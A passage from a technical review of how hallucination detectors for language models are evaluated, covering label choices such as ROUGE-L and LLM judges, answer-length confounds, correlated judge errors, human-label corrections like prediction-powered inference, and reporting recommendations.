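- G-NLL is the negative logarithm of the probability of the answer obtained by always taking the most likely token. It is the logarithmic form of sequence probability.
- SentenceSAR starts from the probabilities of sampled answers and lowers the uncertainty when the samples resemble each other.
- P(True) asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "True".
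- TokenSAR gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the answer's meaning.

| Method | Share of top-three places, averaged judges | Share with the most flattering labels |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| SentenceSAR | 0.438 | 0.556 |
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| P(True) | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
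| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Semantic entropy, not normalised | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| EigenScore | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

Perplexity and minimum token probability gain the most. Each reaches the top three in one in eight comparisons under the averaged judges, but in half or nearly half with favorable labels. Only TokenSAR gains nothing. The shares of comparisons in which each of the fourteen methods reaches the top three with favorable labels add up to 5.25, so on average about five methods could claim one of the three places.

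These shares are an upper bound for an honest evaluation, because an evaluator who fixes the labels in advance can't choose among them afterward. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has deliberately chosen labels this way, but someone who tries a few published thresholds and reports the one that gives the clearest result is doing a milder version of the same search.

The evidence is also coarse. The reference shares are all multiples of 1/16, which suggests only sixteen comparisons, so perplexity's 0.125 probably represents two of them. Some of the flattering shares, such as 0.444 and 0.667, aren't multiples of 1/16, so the two columns may cover different sets of comparisons. A tiny difference in AUROC can also decide whether a detector places in the top three.

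Ielanskyi and colleagues also compared whole rankings of detectors. On CoQA and SQuAD, the rankings differed mainly between the judges and the word-overlap scores. The judges' rankings were closer to those from BLEU and ROUGE-2 than to those from other ROUGE variants, which Ielanskyi and colleagues take as a sign that judges might be more reliable. This argument is weak because BLEU and ROUGE-2 return zero for many short texts whether or not the answer is right.

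### How much of this is answer length?

Santilli and colleagues measured the rank correlation between answer length and the labels from each correctness function. The correlation is −0.5 to −0.7 for ROUGE-L F1 (depending on the threshold), −0.6 for SQuAD F1, −0.7 for BERTScore, and −0.4 or −0.5 for SentenceBERT. It is −0.1 for AlignScore and 0.0 for ROUGE-L recall and the judge. The unstable rankings therefore come from the correctness functions that penalise length.

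*The Illusion of Progress* reports how strongly each detector's score correlates with length:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| eRank | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.31 | −0.75 |
| LogDet | −0.19 | 0.31 |

EigenScore and eRank correlate most consistently with length, and both lose at least 0.2 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers when the judge replaces ROUGE-L. Semantic entropy depends less on length and loses about half as much. Perplexity and length-normalised entropy divide by the number of tokens but still correlate with length, in opposite directions for the two models. This can happen because the average token in a long answer may be more or less predictable than the average token in a short one.

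The simplest test is to use length as a detector. On Mistral's answers, the length of a single answer has the highest AUROC of all nine scores under ROUGE-L's labels, on every dataset, with or without worked examples. On NQ-Open without examples, it reaches 0.934, ahead of eRank's 0.925, but its AUROC drops to 0.634 with the judge's labels. Most of the apparently excellent detection on this dataset could therefore be achieved just by counting tokens.

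Length still predicts wrong answers better than chance when the judge labels the answers, because wrong answers in this study are longer on average. A good detector can therefore correlate with length because it finds wrong answers, so a correlation isn't enough to establish the paper's claim that sophisticated methods "primarily capture length effects". A better test would compare right and wrong answers of similar length, which a detector that only measures length couldn't tell apart.

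### Repeating the same answer

To show how easily the evaluation can reward length, *The Illusion of Progress* repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information, and measured AUROC again with ROUGE-L labels:

| Dataset | Original | One repetition | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

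Repetition lowers an answer's ROUGE-L score and raises the detector's AUROC, although the caption describes this as manipulating ROUGE scores. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "It's Paris", which has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.67. Repeating the answer once makes it four words long and lowers the score to 0.4, still above the 0.3 threshold. A second repetition makes it six words long and lowers the score to 0.29, so a correct answer is labelled incorrect. The answer "Paris" alone would pass even after four repetitions, with a score of 0.33. As repetitions are added, the labels therefore depend more on how closely the original answer matched the reference in length.

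The paper doesn't name the detector in this test. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's in the main table, but the value for SQuAD doesn't. Repeated text may also change the detector's scores, because a model can easily predict a sentence it has just seen. The test shows that AUROC can rise by up to 0.11 without any gain in finding false answers, but it doesn't separate the effect on the labels from the effect on the scores.

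### Why the length baselines disagree

The three studies reach different conclusions about length when judges supply the labels:

- Santilli and colleagues find that the length baselines rank last, and their correlation with the judge's labels is 0.0.
- *The Illusion of Progress* finds that length rivals complex detectors. The length of a single answer has an average AUROC of 0.64 for both models without worked examples, and 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral with them.
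- Ielanskyi and colleagues find that the length of the answer reaches the top three in 31% of comparisons, more often than perplexity or EigenScore.

Part of the disagreement is about wording. According to *The Illusion of Progress*, simple measures of length can match or exceed semantic entropy. Under the judge's labels, the best of its three length measures beats semantic entropy in only one of twelve combinations of model, dataset and prompt, by 0.705 to 0.698, and ties in another. In both cases, that measure is the average length of ten sampled answers, which requires as many samples as semantic entropy. Length is more competitive with weaker detectors such as perplexity. The length of a single answer beats perplexity in all six tests on Mistral's answers but loses to it in all six on Llama's.

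A difference remains between an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69 and a correlation of zero. The prompt is the most likely cause. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which makes right and wrong answers similar in form. The other prompt asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", an instruction Mistral often didn't follow. Right answers can then be two words long, while wrong ones may run to a paragraph.

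*The Illusion of Progress* provides a partial test of this explanation. The researchers asked Mistral the same questions with four instructions and compared the lengths of correct and incorrect answers:

| Instruction | Mean length of incorrect answers relative to correct ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| as briefly as possible | 2.2 times | 69.7% |
| in few words | 2.1 times | 69.8% |
| no instruction about length | 1.4 times | 63.4% |
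| detailed and comprehensive | 1.0 times | 60.4% |

When Mistral gives long answers, their length no longer distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. Whether length is informative therefore depends on how a model responds to a particular prompt, and a length baseline that works with one prompt may fail with another. The table supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't include a prompt that asks for one complete sentence.

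The paper also argues from this experiment that length helps cause hallucinations, since accuracy falls as answers get longer. But a detailed answer makes more claims, so a judge has more chances to find a false one. The paper's appendix says the opposite, that length "is not a direct causal factor".

Other explanations account for less of the gap:

Both studies used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and in *The Illusion of Progress* length is informative for both models tested. But Santilli and colleagues report the length result only as an average over four models, so Mistral may have differed from the others.

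**Decoding.** Santilli and colleagues always took the most likely token, while *The Illusion of Progress* sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which gives nearly the same answers. Decoding could matter more for Ielanskyi and colleagues, who used beam search, a method that keeps several candidate answers and returns the most probable one. Each extra token lowers an answer's probability, so beam search tends to favour short answers. A long answer may therefore be a stronger sign that the model found no good short one.

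*The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as wrong, and they are usually longer than an answer such as "Paris". This could raise the score of answer length as a detector when Llama is given worked examples, since it often refuses then. Refusals can't explain Mistral's results, because Mistral refused only 2% of the NQ-Open questions without examples and length still scored 0.634.

If the GPT-4o-mini judge wrongly rejects long correct answers more often than short ones, it would inflate the length baseline's score as ROUGE-L does, though by less. The human study in *The Illusion of Progress* doesn't break down the judge's errors by answer length, so this remains possible.

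The results of Ielanskyi and colleagues are consistent with length being informative in some set-ups and not in others. G-NLL and perplexity both measure the probability of an answer, but only G-NLL grows with length. Under the averaged judges, G-NLL ranks in the top three in 38% of comparisons and perplexity in 13%. In the study by Santilli and colleagues, where length was uninformative, perplexity slightly outperformed sequence probability under the judge.

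Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that length normalisation is harmful in nearly all the settings they tried, but their own results show the opposite for semantic entropy. The normalised version ranks in the top three in 56% of comparisons, and the unnormalised version in 13%. Whether a detector should correct for length therefore depends on the detector as well as the prompt. Neither study varied the prompt while keeping the models, datasets and judge the same.

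## What kind of labels make a comparison stable?

A comparison is stable if another reasonable set of labels would give the same ranking of detectors. A stable comparison can still be wrong, because sets of labels that share an error can produce the same wrong ranking. Evaluators can average over several judges, choose tasks where a program checks the answers, keep the quality score continuous, or correct a judge's labels with human ones, but each method removes only some labelling errors.

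### Averaging over judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose a procedure called SP-MoJI, for "selective prediction using mixture of judges and instructions". The evaluator has several judges label the same answers, varying the judges' model, prompt and temperature while keeping the detector's scores fixed. The evaluator then computes an AUROC from each judge's labels and averages the AUROCs.

Averaging the labels first, for example by majority vote, can give a different result. Here are four invented answers and three judges:

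| Answer | Detector score | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Q | 0.7 | incorrect | correct | correct | correct |
| R | 0.4 | correct | incorrect | correct | correct |
| S | 0.2 | correct | correct | incorrect | correct |

The detector's AUROC is 1 under judge 1, 0.75 under judge 2 and 0.5 under judge 3, so SP-MoJI gives 0.75. The majority vote labels only P incorrect, and the detector gives P the highest score, so its AUROC against the majority labels is 1. SP-MoJI keeps the judges' disagreement about Q, R and S, which the vote discards.

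Neither the mean of the judges' AUROCs nor the AUROC under their majority vote is always closer to the true value. Suppose that half of the answers are wrong and that each of three judges flips 10% of the labels, independently of the detector and of the other judges. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then score 0.74 under each judge, and the mean would also be 0.74. Averaging reduces the random variation between judges but doesn't correct the shift toward 0.5. A majority vote would flip only 2.8% of the labels and give 0.78, but this advantage depends on the judges making different mistakes.

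Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. For selected combinations of model and dataset, they made 14 judge calls per answer and computed an AUROC from each call. They then repeatedly drew n of these AUROCs at random, with replacement, and recorded how much the mean varied. With one judge, the standard deviation reached 0.04, or about ±0.08 at 95% confidence. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

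The standard deviation halves because of the resampling. The mean of n independent draws has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so 0.04 falls to 0.02 with four draws and 0.013 with ten. The 0.04 is more informative because it shows how far apart the judges were. But it doesn't measure the uncertainty of a comparison, since changing the judge may raise or lower two detectors' scores together. The standard deviation of the difference between the two scores would be more useful.

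Judging the answers from all the experiments took under 40 million tokens and cost only about $40, because the judges' replies are short. Generating the answers and computing the detectors' scores took around 600 GPU-hours.

The quality of the average depends on the judges, because a judge with an unsuitable prompt gets the same weight as a good one. This would happen with the equivalence prompt on COLLIE. If half of the judges use that prompt and half use the correctness prompt, the average also mixes two definitions of correctness. It will vary less than the average of either half, but what it measures is less clear.

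### Errors that judges share

If every judge rejects the same correct answer, that answer is mislabeled in every AUROC that enters the mean, so averaging does not remove the error. The earlier example with five unusually worded answers would give the same result with one judge or a hundred if they all rejected those five. The resampling test cannot detect such an error either, because it measures only how far the judges are from their own average.

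Shared errors seem to be common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. Kohli measured the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors and converted it into an effective number of independent judges:

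effective number = K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With K = 9 and ρ = 0.391, the effective number of judges is 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. As K grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6, so adding more judges of this kind would hardly help.

Better voting rules didn't help much either. Weighting the judges by accuracy or modelling each one's error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have reached.

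Stronger judges make fewer errors, but they may be more likely to make the same ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The errors of these and other frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller open models. A panel that mixed the two groups therefore provided more independent evidence, but on this dataset its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong judges (91.5% against 93.3%).

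Calling the same model again adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), panels of repeated calls to one Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. Mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make the errors independent.

The judges in these experiments did not compare short answers with a reference, and having a reference should prevent some shared mistakes. People also disagree on many of Kohli's items. The exact correlations therefore may not hold on TriviaQA, but they are a good reason not to count 14 judge calls as 14 independent opinions.

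Shared errors harm a detector comparison most when they come from a common misconception. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers to grade other models and found that this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because the grader accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. If all the judges share the tested model's misconception, a detector based on disagreement gets credit for missing the error, and averaging over the judges doesn't correct this.

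### Labels from a program

Labels based on exact correctness don't need a judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every unit test. A unit test runs the code on a chosen input and checks the result. For COLLIE, they used the dataset's own checking program.

Labels from running a program's tests are the same on every run and don't depend on wording, a reference answer or a similarity threshold. If a model's long programs fail their tests more often, a detector may legitimately use length, because the pattern is a property of the programs. Some labels are still wrong, because a faulty program can pass if no test covers the fault.

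Switching to code changes the task, and a detector that finds failing code may not find false trivia answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the best methods differ by task. EigenScore and G-NLL did well on code, where outputs are longer, but EigenScore rarely reached the top three on question answering. Perplexity was not the best choice for any task.

The share of wrong answers also differs between datasets. The tested models solved 7% to 35% of the BigCodeBench tasks and 14% to 49% of the COLLIE tasks, but answered 74% to 96% of the answerable SQuAD questions correctly. AUROC doesn't depend directly on this share, but the kinds of mistakes probably differ too. A model may fail most coding tasks because they are hard, while its SQuAD errors may come from ambiguous questions.

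Some question-answering tasks also allow exact checks. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses plain accuracy for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions are closer in content to trivia than coding tasks are, but the model only picks a letter, so it never phrases the same answer in different ways. Semantic entropy was designed to handle such differences in phrasing, so its advantage can't appear on a multiple-choice test.

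Exact labels are the best choice when the detector is meant for code or another checkable task. If it is meant for open questions, tests with exact labels can show that it works on some task and that labelling errors don't explain the result, but they can't establish how it ranks against other detectors on trivia.

### Unanswerable questions and shuffled passages

Ielanskyi and colleagues also tried two tests that don't require labeling the answers. One uses unanswerable questions. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that can't be answered from the accompanying passage, and Known-Unknowns contains questions whose answers are unknown or controversial. The label is only whether a question is answerable, so AUROC is the probability that an unanswerable question gets a higher detector score than an answerable one.

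In the other test, the researchers damaged the input by shuffling a growing share of the words in CoQA and SQuAD passages. For each question, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the share of shuffled words and the detector's score. Suppose they shuffle 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the words, and the scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Only two neighbouring scores are in the wrong order, so the correlation is 0.9. The detector's result is the average correlation over all questions.

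The labels contain almost no error, since the experimenter knows how many words moved. But they describe the question, while a hallucination detector should assess the answer. If a model responds to an unanswerable question by saying that the passage doesn't contain the answer, the reply is correct and should get a low score, but the test counts that low score as a mistake. The test also penalizes the detector for correctly giving a high score to a false answer when the question is answerable.

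The statistic used in these tests is also stricter than the principle behind them. Ielanskyi and colleagues require only that uncertainty be "not lower" on unfamiliar or damaged inputs, so it can stay the same. This makes sense, because a model may still find a one-word answer in a half-shuffled passage. But a detector gets a good rank correlation only if its score rises.

Their results suggest that the shuffling test measures something different. It was the only setting in which length normalisation helped both perplexity and semantic entropy, and answer length alone did very well. The researchers don't establish why. The test is useful for finding faults, because a detector whose score falls as the passage becomes unreadable has a clear problem, but it is weak evidence for ranking detectors of false answers.

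### A continuous quality score

Another way to avoid the correctness threshold is to leave the similarity score as a number. The usual statistic is then the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) used it for translation and speech recognition, and *LM-Polygraph* (2023) used it to compare uncertainty methods for language models.

To compute it, the evaluator removes answers one at a time, starting with the one the detector rates most suspect, and records the mean quality of the remaining answers. Plotting this mean against the share of answers removed gives a rejection curve. The evaluator then compares the area under this curve with the area from removing answers at random and the area from an oracle that always removes the lowest-quality answer.

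PRR = (detector's area − random area)/(oracle's area − random area)

A value of 1 means the detector did as well as the oracle, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative value means it did worse. If the quality score is continuous, there is no need to choose a correctness threshold.

The errors in the score remain. Take four invented answers, with ROUGE-L F1 as the quality score:

- Answer 1 is correct, consists of one word and scores 1.
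- Answer 2 is correct, is a full sentence and scores 0.3.
- Answer 3 is wrong, shares words with the reference and scores 0.5.
- Answer 4 is wrong and scores 0.

Detector F removes answers 4, 3 and 2, which is the correct order. Detector G removes 4, 2 and 3, so it rejects answer 2, a correct sentence, before answer 3, which is wrong. The table shows the mean quality of the remaining answers, measured first by ROUGE-L and then by a true quality of 1 or 0. The average of the four steps replaces the area.

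| Answers removed | F, ROUGE-L | G, ROUGE-L | F, truth | G, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| two | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| average | 0.675 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| PRR | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

G beats F under ROUGE-L but loses to it under true correctness, even though the calculation uses no threshold. Santilli and colleagues show that this concern is realistic. Among answers on which all their annotators agreed, the raw ROUGE-L F1 score depended strongly on length and favoured short answers, while AlignScore did not depend on length and clearly separated correct answers from incorrect ones. PRR should therefore be much safer with AlignScore than with ROUGE-L. Santilli and colleagues also suggest that length inflated the rank of sequence probability in *LM-Polygraph*.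 Those results were measured by PRR, so the lack of a threshold would not have protected them.

PRR also requires choosing how much of the curve to use. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* stops at 50% because users would rarely reject more than half of the answers. *ReDAct* (2026), a study of when AI agents should defer to a larger model, also stops there, on the grounds that rejecting too much artificially inflates quality. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses the first 10% of the curve for one dataset and the first 30% for another, to match the share of hallucinations in each. Agnimo and colleagues use the whole curve and set quality to 1 once no answers remain.

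The cut-off can change the result of a comparison. In the example, F and G are tied if the curve stops after one removal, and differ only if it continues. So PRR values from papers with different cut-offs are not comparable.

PRR is most useful when an output can be partly right, as with translations or long answers that contain some false claims. For a question with a one-word answer, the difference between 0.3 and 1 on ROUGE-L mostly reflects how the model phrased the answer, so a binary label from a good judge is more informative.

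### Why one error rate is not enough

People can label a few hundred answers even when they can't label thousands. Researchers often use these labels only to show that a judge agrees with people, and then rely on the judge. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises this practice and proposes including the human labels in the estimate.

The simplest correction is to estimate the judge's error rates from the human labels and assume that these rates apply equally to all answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes corrections of this type, called Rogan–Gladen estimators, for averages such as accuracy. The equivalent for AUROC is to divide its measured distance from 0.5 by the shrinkage factor 1 − a − b.

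This works if the errors are independent of the detector's score and can do serious harm if they aren't. In the earlier length example, the correctness function rejected every long correct answer, so a was 1/3, b was 0 and the factor was 2/3. Applying the correction gives:

| Detector | True AUROC | Measured | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| length only | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| length-blind | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
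| length first, then the length-blind score | 0.65 | 0.93 | 1.15 |

The correction recovers the true AUROC for the length-blind detector, but it makes the useless detector look perfect and gives the combined detector an impossible value. The errors had already inflated the measured AUROCs of the last two detectors, and the correction treats the excess as real skill.

The evaluator must therefore let the error rate vary with the detector's score. In this example, human checks would show that half of the long answers labelled incorrect are actually correct, while the labels of short answers are all accurate. The evaluator can so count each long answer labelled incorrect as half incorrect and half correct. With these weights, the length-only detector gets its true AUROC of 0.5.

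A general version of this would divide the scores into bands and estimate an error rate for each, but the bands must be narrow enough. With only two bands, long and short, the combined detector's AUROC would be 0.575 instead of 0.65, because all the long answers would have the same weight and the detector would get no credit for ordering them correctly. Narrower bands need more human labels, and the evaluator has to estimate the error rates again for every detector.

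### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a correction that doesn't need a model of the judge's errors. It averages the judge's labels over all the answers, then adds the average difference between human and judge labels (human minus judge) on a random sample. Suppose a judge labels 40% of 5,000 answers incorrect. On a separate random sample of 200 answers from the same source, the judge labels 84 incorrect and people label 74 incorrect. The judge's rate is 5 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 35%.

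*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any sample sizes. It is unbiased no matter which answers the judge gets wrong, because a random sample contains each type of error in its true proportion on average.

These results concern averages over single answers, while AUROC is an average over pairs, so applying the method to detectors takes an extra step. The simplest version corrects the lead of one detector over another:

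corrected lead = judge's lead on the unchecked answers + (human lead − judge's lead on the checked answers)

Suppose that, with the judge's labels, detector A beats detector B by 0.040 on the unchecked answers. On 300 randomly chosen answers that people have checked, A leads by 0.035 with the judge's labels but trails by 0.010 with the human ones. The corrected lead is 0.040 + (−0.010 − 0.035) = −0.005, so A's apparent advantage disappears. Any dependence between the judge's errors and the detectors' scores also appears in the checked sample, and the term in parentheses corrects for it.

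*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same form to compare the average quality of two systems, but multiplies both judge terms by a number λ. At λ = 0, only the human labels count. With the best λ, the estimate's variance is never larger than it would be with human labels alone, so a poor judge does no harm beyond the cost of running it. The proof covers differences between averages, but the same reasoning should hold approximately for AUROC in large samples.

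The correction can also work answer by answer. Write 1 for "incorrect" and 0 for "correct", and let π be the probability that people check a given answer. Unchecked answers keep the judge's label. For a checked answer:

corrected label = judge's label + (human label − judge's label)/π

Suppose people check one answer in ten and find that the judge has labelled a correct answer (0) as incorrect (1). The corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1, or −9. For every such error that people find, about nine others remain unchecked with a label of 1, and the −9 cancels them.

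If y stands for a corrected label, the AUROC becomes:

AUROC = Σ yᵢ(1 − yⱼ)hᵢⱼ / Σ yᵢ(1 − yⱼ)

The sums run over all pairs of different answers, and hᵢⱼ is 1 if answer i has the higher detector score, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. With perfect labels, the fraction is ordinary AUROC. If each answer is chosen for checking independently and with a known probability, the numerator and denominator both have the right expected value, however the judge's errors relate to the detector scores. The fraction is therefore approximately right in large samples.

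Medical statisticians have long faced the same problem, because doctors often confirm a diagnosis in only some of the patients they test. *Nonparametric Estimation of ROC Surfaces Under Verification Bias* (2016) mentions a corrected estimator of AUROC from 2006, and *Improving estimation of the volume under the ROC surface* (2019) replaces each disease label with a corrected one in a three-class version of AUROC. Divekar and Majumder's *PRECISE* extends prediction-powered inference to measures of search quality and reports that as few as 100 human-annotated queries are enough. Prediction-powered inference therefore looks feasible for hallucination detectors, but it still needs to be tested on their scores with a realistic number of labels.

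*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) fits a statistical model to the scores of several classifiers at once and uses it to infer the missing labels. This reduced estimation error 5.1-fold compared with using the labelled data alone. The method could be risky for hallucination detectors, because several of them depend on answer length and the inferred labels might reflect length instead of correctness.

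### How many answers people should check

Human labels can settle large disagreements but not small ones. If people check 300 answers and find 100 wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 estimated from these labels alone has a standard error of about 0.03. The difference in AUROC between two such detectors has about the same standard error if their chance errors have a correlation of 0.5.

On Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, semantic entropy scored 0.09 lower than eRank with ROUGE-L labels and 0.05 higher with a judge's labels. A sample of 300 human-labeled answers would probably be enough to show which result was closer to the truth. Confirming a lead of 0.002, like some that Wang and colleagues reported, would require a standard error of about 0.001, and therefore about 250,000 human labels.

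A good judge reduces the number of human labels needed. But as Kohli notes, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut that number by more than half. The saving may be larger for trivia questions, because a judge with a reference answer can be more accurate than the tested model.

Evaluators can also choose more carefully which answers people check. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* recommends collecting more human labels where the judge's ratings predict human ratings poorly. For example, people could check half of the answers on which two judges disagree and one in twenty of the rest. Each checked answer would then count as 2 answers in the first group and 20 in the second.

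Answers on which the judges agree must have some chance of selection, because errors that all the judges share occur only among those answers. The evaluator also has to record each answer's probability of selection so that an enriched sample, like the one in *The Illusion of Progress*, can be reweighted to represent all of the model's answers.

A sample from one dataset can't safely be used to correct results on another, because a judge that is reliable on TriviaQA may make different errors on SimpleQA. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which combines human and model audits of multiple-choice benchmarks, lists representative sampling and stable judge behaviour among its assumptions.

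Even a perfect correction reproduces only the annotators' standard, including the mistakes in any references they were told to follow. Annotators who can look up the facts would avoid these mistakes, but checking each answer would take longer, so the same budget would buy fewer labels.

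## How should robustness be reported?

The three re-evaluations from 2025 each recommend part of a reporting procedure. Santilli and colleagues recommend labelling answers with a judge where possible, and checking the judge against human annotators before using it on a new task or dataset. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging over several judges, adding tasks with exact correctness and summarising the results as Elo ratings. *The Illusion of Progress* recommends testing detectors with and without worked examples in the prompt. The other steps below are inferences from the labelling errors already described.

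### Choices to make before scoring the detectors

The evaluator first generates the model's answers and has people label a random sample of them. These labels help the evaluator choose one main correctness function and a small set of reasonable alternatives, which the evaluator writes down before computing the detectors' scores. The evaluator can try many correctness functions on the human labels without favoring any detector, but choosing among them after seeing the detectors' results can bias the comparison. Ielanskyi and colleagues could improve the standing of almost every method by choosing its labels this way.

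An alternative is reasonable if someone who knew the task and the form of the answers, but not the results, could defend it. For short trivia answers, reasonable alternatives might include a judge from another model family, the main judge with a different prompt, AlignScore at 0.5, ROUGE-L recall, and the main judge's labels with refusals left out. A ROUGE-L F1 threshold from an older paper is useful for comparison with that paper, but the evaluator should say that this is why it was included.

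An evaluator who tunes a threshold on human labels should report agreement on different human labels. Santilli and colleagues chose a BERTScore threshold of 0.8 because it agreed best with their annotators, so its kappa with the same annotators is probably slightly too high. Tuning on half of the human sample and reporting agreement on the other half would avoid this.

Evaluators should also set the direction of each detector's score in advance. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from four small models. Cherif concluded that three of the detectors tended to give correct answers higher scores, and reversed those three scores before reporting the results. For a detector that checks answers against retrieved documents, the reversal raised AUROC from 0.38 to 0.62 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But the detector's AUROC on all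 600 answers was 0.454 after the reversal, so it must have been 0.546 before. Users have no labels to work out the direction from, so evaluators should report AUROC in the intended direction even when it is below 0.5.

### What to publish about the labels

Ielanskyi and colleagues set a good example of disclosure. They list the model, prompt and temperature of every judge configuration, print both prompts in full and explain how a program turned each reply into a label. Even so, nobody could reproduce their labels exactly, because the judges ran through an online service at reduced numerical precision and without a fixed random seed, and a name such as "Llama3 70B" covers several releases. A report should therefore give the exact model version and the date of the judge calls, and state the rule for refusals.

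It would help even more to publish a file with each question, reference and answer, every detector's score and every label. Anyone who doubted the judge could then recompute the results with other labels, without regenerating the answers.

For each correctness function, readers need the share of answers it labels wrong, its agreement with human judgements, and every detector's AUROC. The table shows these using the earlier figures from *The Illusion of Progress* for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, with no worked examples in the prompt.

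| Correctness function | Labelled wrong | Kappa with people | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | Length-normalised entropy | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, 0.3 | 92.2% | 0.14 | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.934 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 61.0% | 0.72 | 0.729 | 0.669 | 0.645 | 0.634 |

EigenScore would look excellent if the table reported only the three detectors' AUROCs under ROUGE-L. The other columns cast doubt on that result by showing that ROUGE-L marks nearly every answer incorrect, that people mostly disagree with it, and that counting tokens beats all three detectors. The kappas for agreement with people, though, come from the enriched sample described earlier.

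The number of answers in the smaller class matters too. In Cherif's study, one detector reached an AUROC of 0.932 on 200 answers to multiple-choice science questions, of which only five were wrong. Its 95% interval, from 0.883 to 0.976, looks narrow for so little evidence. Cherif computed it by bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the existing answers. Every sample draws its wrong answers from the same five, so the interval can't reflect other kinds of wrong answers.

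### The whole threshold curve

When a correctness function needs a threshold, the report should plot the share of answers labelled wrong, the labels' agreement with human judgements and each detector's AUROC against that threshold. Santilli and colleagues plot the agreement for five similarity scores on three datasets. Adding the AUROCs would show whether the ranking of detectors changes at thresholds where the labels agree well with human judgements or only where they agree poorly.

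Suppose detector A leads at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.25, where kappa is about 0.5, and detector B leads only above 0.4, where kappa is below 0.1. B's lead is then weak evidence against A. If the lead instead switched from A to B at 0.15, in the middle of the range where kappa is about 0.5, the evaluator shouldn't name a winner from this similarity score.

AUROC at a few thresholds can't replace the full curve of AUROC against the threshold, because the order of two detectors could change anywhere in between. With a one-word reference, for example, raising the ROUGE-L F1 threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 relabels every correct answer of six to nineteen words as incorrect. The evaluator can compute AUROC at every similarity value that occurs in the data, since the labels change only at those values. Marking the part of the curve where one class has very few answers is also useful, because AUROC is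 unstable there.

### Length as a baseline

All three re-evaluations include answer length as a baseline, but length can mean several things. A detector that samples ten answers per question should face a baseline that can use all ten. On TriviaQA, with worked examples and the judge's labels, *The Illusion of Progress* reports these AUROCs:

| Length measure | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| length of the single answer | 0.640 | 0.729 |
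| mean length of the ten samples | 0.716 | 0.750 |
| standard deviation of their lengths | 0.806 | 0.665 |

Of the three length measures, the spread of lengths is the best for Llama and the worst for Mistral. Choosing the best measure after seeing the results would give the baseline an unfair advantage, and choosing only the single answer's length could make a ten-sample detector look better than it should. Evaluators can report all three using the samples they already have.

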